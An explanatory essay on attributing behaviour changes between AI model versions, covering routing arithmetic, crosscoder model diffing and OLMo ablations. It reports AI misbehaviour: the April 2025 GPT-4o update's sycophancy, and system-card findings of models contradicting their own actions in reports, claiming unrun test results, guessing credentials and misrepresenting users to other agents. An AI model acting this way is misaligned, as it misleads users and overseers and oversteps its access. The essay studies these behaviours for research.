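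### The model and the system around it

Outsiders can't measure how a closed model's internals change between versions, because fitting a probe requires access to activations. They see only behaviour, which also depends on the system around the model. The developer places instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Filters block some requests, and routing may send others to a different model. Each of these can change while the weights stay the same.

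Routing can produce an apparent improvement by itself. If a share r of the test prompts goes to a fallback model, the measured score is

S = (1 − r) S_main + r S_fallback

Suppose the main model scores 0.70 and the fallback model 0.50. If a filter sends 40% of the prompts to the fallback model, the system scores 0.62. If the developer relaxes the filter to send only 10%, the score rises to 0.68, although neither model has changed.

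### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a model's developer may be unable to tell which change caused a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

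The update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy once they were combined. The user-feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

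Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined, as in this invented example. Suppose the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1.0, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4. With one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.6, and with two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to reinforce it. Each change would pass a test on its own, and leaving out any one of them would prevent the problem. The whole effect is then the three-way interaction β_dap, so it can't be attributed to any single change.

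OpenAI was in a much better position than outsiders to investigate, because it often tests small adjustments separately before combining them. But none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its account gives no sycophancy scores for models with a single change, or for models with one change left out. OpenAI's explanation is therefore an informed hypothesis, and its cautious wording is appropriate.

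The rollback is good evidence about the update as a whole, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers, but not about the individual changes, which the company reversed all together. OpenAI also changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, before starting the full rollback on Monday. Someone who compared answers from Saturday with answers from early Monday could therefore have seen an improvement from the new prompt alone. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company planned to refine both training techniques and system prompts for later versions, so the next comparison would again involve more than one change.

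### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Developers now publish long reports with their models, but these describe the results of training in far more detail than the training itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and the section on training data and process takes up less than one. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. It mentions deduplication but doesn't give the method or the amount of text removed. It also omits the number of tokens, the shares of the mixture, the architecture and any list of changes since Fable 5, so an outsider can't tell how many training choices changed between versions.

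The evaluations are more informative, and some address the problem of comparing versions. Anthropic searched reinforcement-learning episodes for cases where the model's final report contradicted what it had done. Each Claude model was trained on a different mix of environments (tasks with automatic rewards), so Anthropic also compared the models on the environments they shared. In those environments, the rate of contradictory reports was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The measured rate of credential misuse depended on the choice of environments. Mythos 5.1 had no flagged episodes in a fixed set of older environments, but 0.43% of episodes were flagged across its full training mix.

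Using shared environments prevents a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in the model. It doesn't show what caused the fall from 0.59% to 0.18%, because the models differ in many ways.

The next pair of versions will be just as hard to interpret, as a problem Anthropic found during training shows. Some computer-use tasks began at a login screen without giving the model a password, which rewarded guessing. In a later test with different tasks, Mythos 5.1 and all the other production Claude models tried to guess credentials every time. About half of the computer-use environments either encouraged some form of hacking or left an opening for it. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future runs and added new ones that discourage hacking. If a later model guesses passwords less often, outsiders won't know whether the removal, the addition or something else was responsible.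 Anthropic could find out by training four times from the same checkpoint, with only the removal, only the addition, both, and neither.

Changes to the system around the model can also complicate the developer's own comparisons. Internal monitoring suggested that Fable 5.1 might misrepresent users' intentions to other AI agents slightly more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic notes that changes to its internal safeguards and instructions could explain this difference even if the model's behaviour did not change.

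Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is the general release, with additional safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved users. Given the same input, any internal measure has the same value in both. If the two products behave differently under the same prompts, tools and settings, training can't be the reason. The pair is useful for studying safeguards, but not the effects of training choices.

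Commercial products can also differ in several safeguards at once. In one automated audit, Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers and did not pass requests to other models. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's slightly higher score for disallowed cyberattacks to the missing classifiers. This is plausible despite the second difference, because the company also found that switching to other models made several scores slightly worse, which would tend to narrow the gap between the two products.

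Anthropic also described the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as one underlying model with different safeguards. The four products don't form a complete two-by-two experiment on weights and safeguards, because the safeguards also changed between versions. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Comparing these two products therefore combines the effects of new weights and new safeguards.

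The card includes some evidence about the model's internals, which only the developer could have produced. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words. In one coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy had won in test runs, although it had not run any. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations at that point referred to a fabricated result. But the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, mostly in conversations already flagged as concerning. The company considers the patterns consistent with earlier models but gives no rates for each version, so readers cannot calculate how the internals changed from one version to the next.

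### Finding features that only one version has

Open weights make internal comparisons possible. Researchers can train a crosscoder on two versions instead of on checkpoints from one run, so that each feature has a shared strength f and a separate output vector for each version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this method to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They scored each feature by the lengths of its two vectors:

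Δ = ½ [1 + (‖v_chat‖ − ‖v_base‖) / max(‖v_chat‖, ‖v_base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when the vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector has length zero. Features with a Δ of at least 0.9 were classified as "chat-only".

A base vector of length zero seems to show that the base model lacks the feature, but it can also be an artefact of how the crosscoder was trained. To keep most features inactive, the original method adds a penalty for each feature:

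penalty = f (‖v_base‖ + ‖v_chat‖)

If a feature is present but weak in the base model, the crosscoder may reduce its total loss by shrinking the base vector to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two, one chat-only and one base-only. The penalty for the pair is f‖v_base‖ + f‖v_chat‖, the same as for the shared feature, so it doesn't discourage the misleading representation.

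To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues tested whether the chat vector also helps to explain the base model's activations h_base. They looked for the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) v_chat − h_base(x)‖²

over many texts x, and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it to the same degree. Separate versions of the test for the reconstructed activations and for the reconstruction error distinguish the two artefacts.

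Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the original crosscoder failed these tests. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors, largely avoided both artefacts. Its chat-only features included one that responds to false statements by the user and several for different kinds of refusal.

Even the better crosscoder gives an incomplete list of differences. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's, then added back what the crosscoder had captured of the difference. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. They also couldn't distinguish a feature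 the model learned in post-training from an old one that had started to respond to different texts.

Gemma's base and chat versions share an architecture, but successive releases may not. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers and reserved a small share of the crosscoder's features for each model. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening each feature changed its own model's answers in the expected direction and had almost no effect on the other model.

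Features that appear exclusive to one model are best treated as leads, because most of them did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data where the true differences were known, reserving features for individual models found more of those differences but usually produced more false positives. Results also depended on the crosscoder's random seed. The feature for the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs of the main design, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that a feature found only in Qwen means that Llama has no matching direction for the concept, though Llama may still have the concept.

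Successive versions are also harder to compare when one is a dense model and the next is a mixture-of-experts model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations of two such models. It concludes that the method still needs considerable modification to capture how the models differ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. A strong new feature for flattery would have been a useful warning, but it would not have shown whether the feedback signal, the memory change or the fresher data had produced it. Showing that would also require measuring the feature in models with only some of these changes, and the comparison covers only the models before and after the update. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims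 about where the features they did find came from. The feature in Qwen could come from Chinese web pages in pretraining, from examples in post-training or from both.

If a developer releases the base model of each version, a feature already present in the new base model can't come from the new post-training. Comparing the two base models also removes post-training as a variable, which leaves three unknown effects (counting interactions) instead of seven, though the effects of data and architecture still can't be separated.

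### What improved mathematics and code in Olmo 3

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both have public data, code and checkpoints, so outsiders can check an explanation of why the two versions differ, which they cannot do for GPT-4o or Claude. Ettinger and colleagues show that base models of both sizes improved substantially in mathematics and code from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3.

| Score | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
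|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.7 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code | 10.4 | 30.7 | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions on science and medicine | 64.6 | 66.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| DeepMind Math (held out) | 16.2 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| LBPP, a code test (held out) | 3.1 | 17.1 | 8.2 | 21.8 |

An obvious possible cause is the larger share of scientific and technical text in pretraining. The source pool contained 137 billion tokens of code and the training mix 409 billion, so the model saw each token about three times on average. Repetition also increased a collection of mathematical web pages from 34 to 152 billion tokens. General web pages fell from 8.1 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.5 trillion in the mix.

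But much else changed between the versions, and the table lists some of the differences. This pair still has fewer confounds than most, because the tokeniser stayed the same and the hyperparameters were largely identical.

| | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Context window in pretraining | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Attention | Full | Limited to 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers |
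| Academic papers | An older collection, peS2o | Newly collected PDFs |
| Mathematical web pages | OpenWebMath | FineMath |
| Long-context stage | No | Yes |
| Benchmarks that guided development | Fewer than a quarter as many | 43 tasks, including mathematics and code during pretraining |

The Olmo 3 team also introduced new deduplication tools and deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data. The change in benchmarks matters because developers tend to choose data that raise the scores they track. Ettinger and colleagues did not test Olmo 3 on the held-out benchmarks before its release, so the gains on those tests show that the improvement isn't limited to the tasks used during development.

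The strongest evidence for the pretraining mix comes from the experiments used to design it. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from a different random mixture of sources. For each task, they fitted a regression that predicts performance from each source's share of the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. They report that the resulting mix performed better than the natural distribution of the pool.

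This is a controlled experiment on data, because the architecture stayed the same and the mixtures varied at random. But it compares two ways of sampling Olmo 3's pool, rather than Olmo 3's data with OLMo 2's. The regressions also come from tiny models, and they predict how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, rather than how often it solves a problem. The experiment suggests that the mix probably helped, but it doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain in mathematics or the 20-point gain in code came from the mix.

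The scores after each training stage suggest that the gains in code and mathematics have different explanations. After pretraining alone, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 19.8 in code, well above the finished OLMo 2's 10.4. Something in pretraining was therefore enough to produce much of the gain in code, and the additional code is a good candidate. In mathematics, Olmo 3 scored only 23.5 after pretraining, far below the finished OLMo 2's 41.7, so its final advantage depended on the later stages, which fits the large effect of the data in the midtraining ablation. The case for upsampled pretraining data as the cause is therefore weaker for mathematics than for code.

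The multiple-choice scores rose by less than 2 points at 7 billion parameters and fell slightly at 32 billion, which is also evidence against the idea that more scientific text makes a model better at science in general.

A more direct test would keep OLMo 2's architecture and later training stages but use Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Anyone with enough compute could run it, and at 1 billion parameters it would take little enough compute to repeat with several seeds. The researcher could then compute internal measures on the same models.

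### The use of version pairs and the missing ablations

Comparing two versions measures the total effect of an update, which is enough for many decisions. OpenAI didn't need to know which change had caused the sycophancy to withdraw the update. Users who depend on a product only need to know whether the new version is better for them. The random seed also matters less, because the question is about one particular model.

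Comparing two versions of a model can also suggest hypotheses, which the developer can test by training models with one change left out. In the invented example from the beginning, the developer could learn a lot about the rise from 0.50 to 0.58 by training three more models.

| Explanation | Without new data | Without new architecture | Without new post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data matter | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
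| The data do harm | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Data and post-training work only together | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

If the data and post-training changes have an effect only together, leaving out either one removes the full 0.08. The two losses then add up to 0.16, twice the total effect, which shows that the changes interact.

Developers can feasibly run such experiments for changes in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, including time spent trying several settings. Retraining without a change in pretraining data is far more expensive, so developers would have to use smaller models or branch from a late checkpoint.

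Outsiders could check a developer's explanation if they had the right information, and not all of it requires public weights.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| A complete list of changes since the previous version | Which explanations are possible |
| Access to fixed versions without system prompts, filters or routing | Whether a difference comes from the weights |
| A label on each answer naming the model that wrote it | Whether fallback models affected a score |
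| Scores for models with one change added or left out | How much each change contributed, and whether changes interact |
| Scores from repeated training with other seeds | Whether an effect is larger than chance |
| Weights of both versions and their base models | Internal measures, and whether a feature existed before post-training |
| Training data, code and intermediate checkpoints | Any explanation, by training the missing models |

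A developer that keeps its weights private could still let outside researchers submit a probe or another internal measure, then run it on both versions and on the models with one change left out. For the GPT-4o update, sycophancy scores for the models with only one change, and for models with one change left out, would have provided much of the evidence needed to test the company's explanation.
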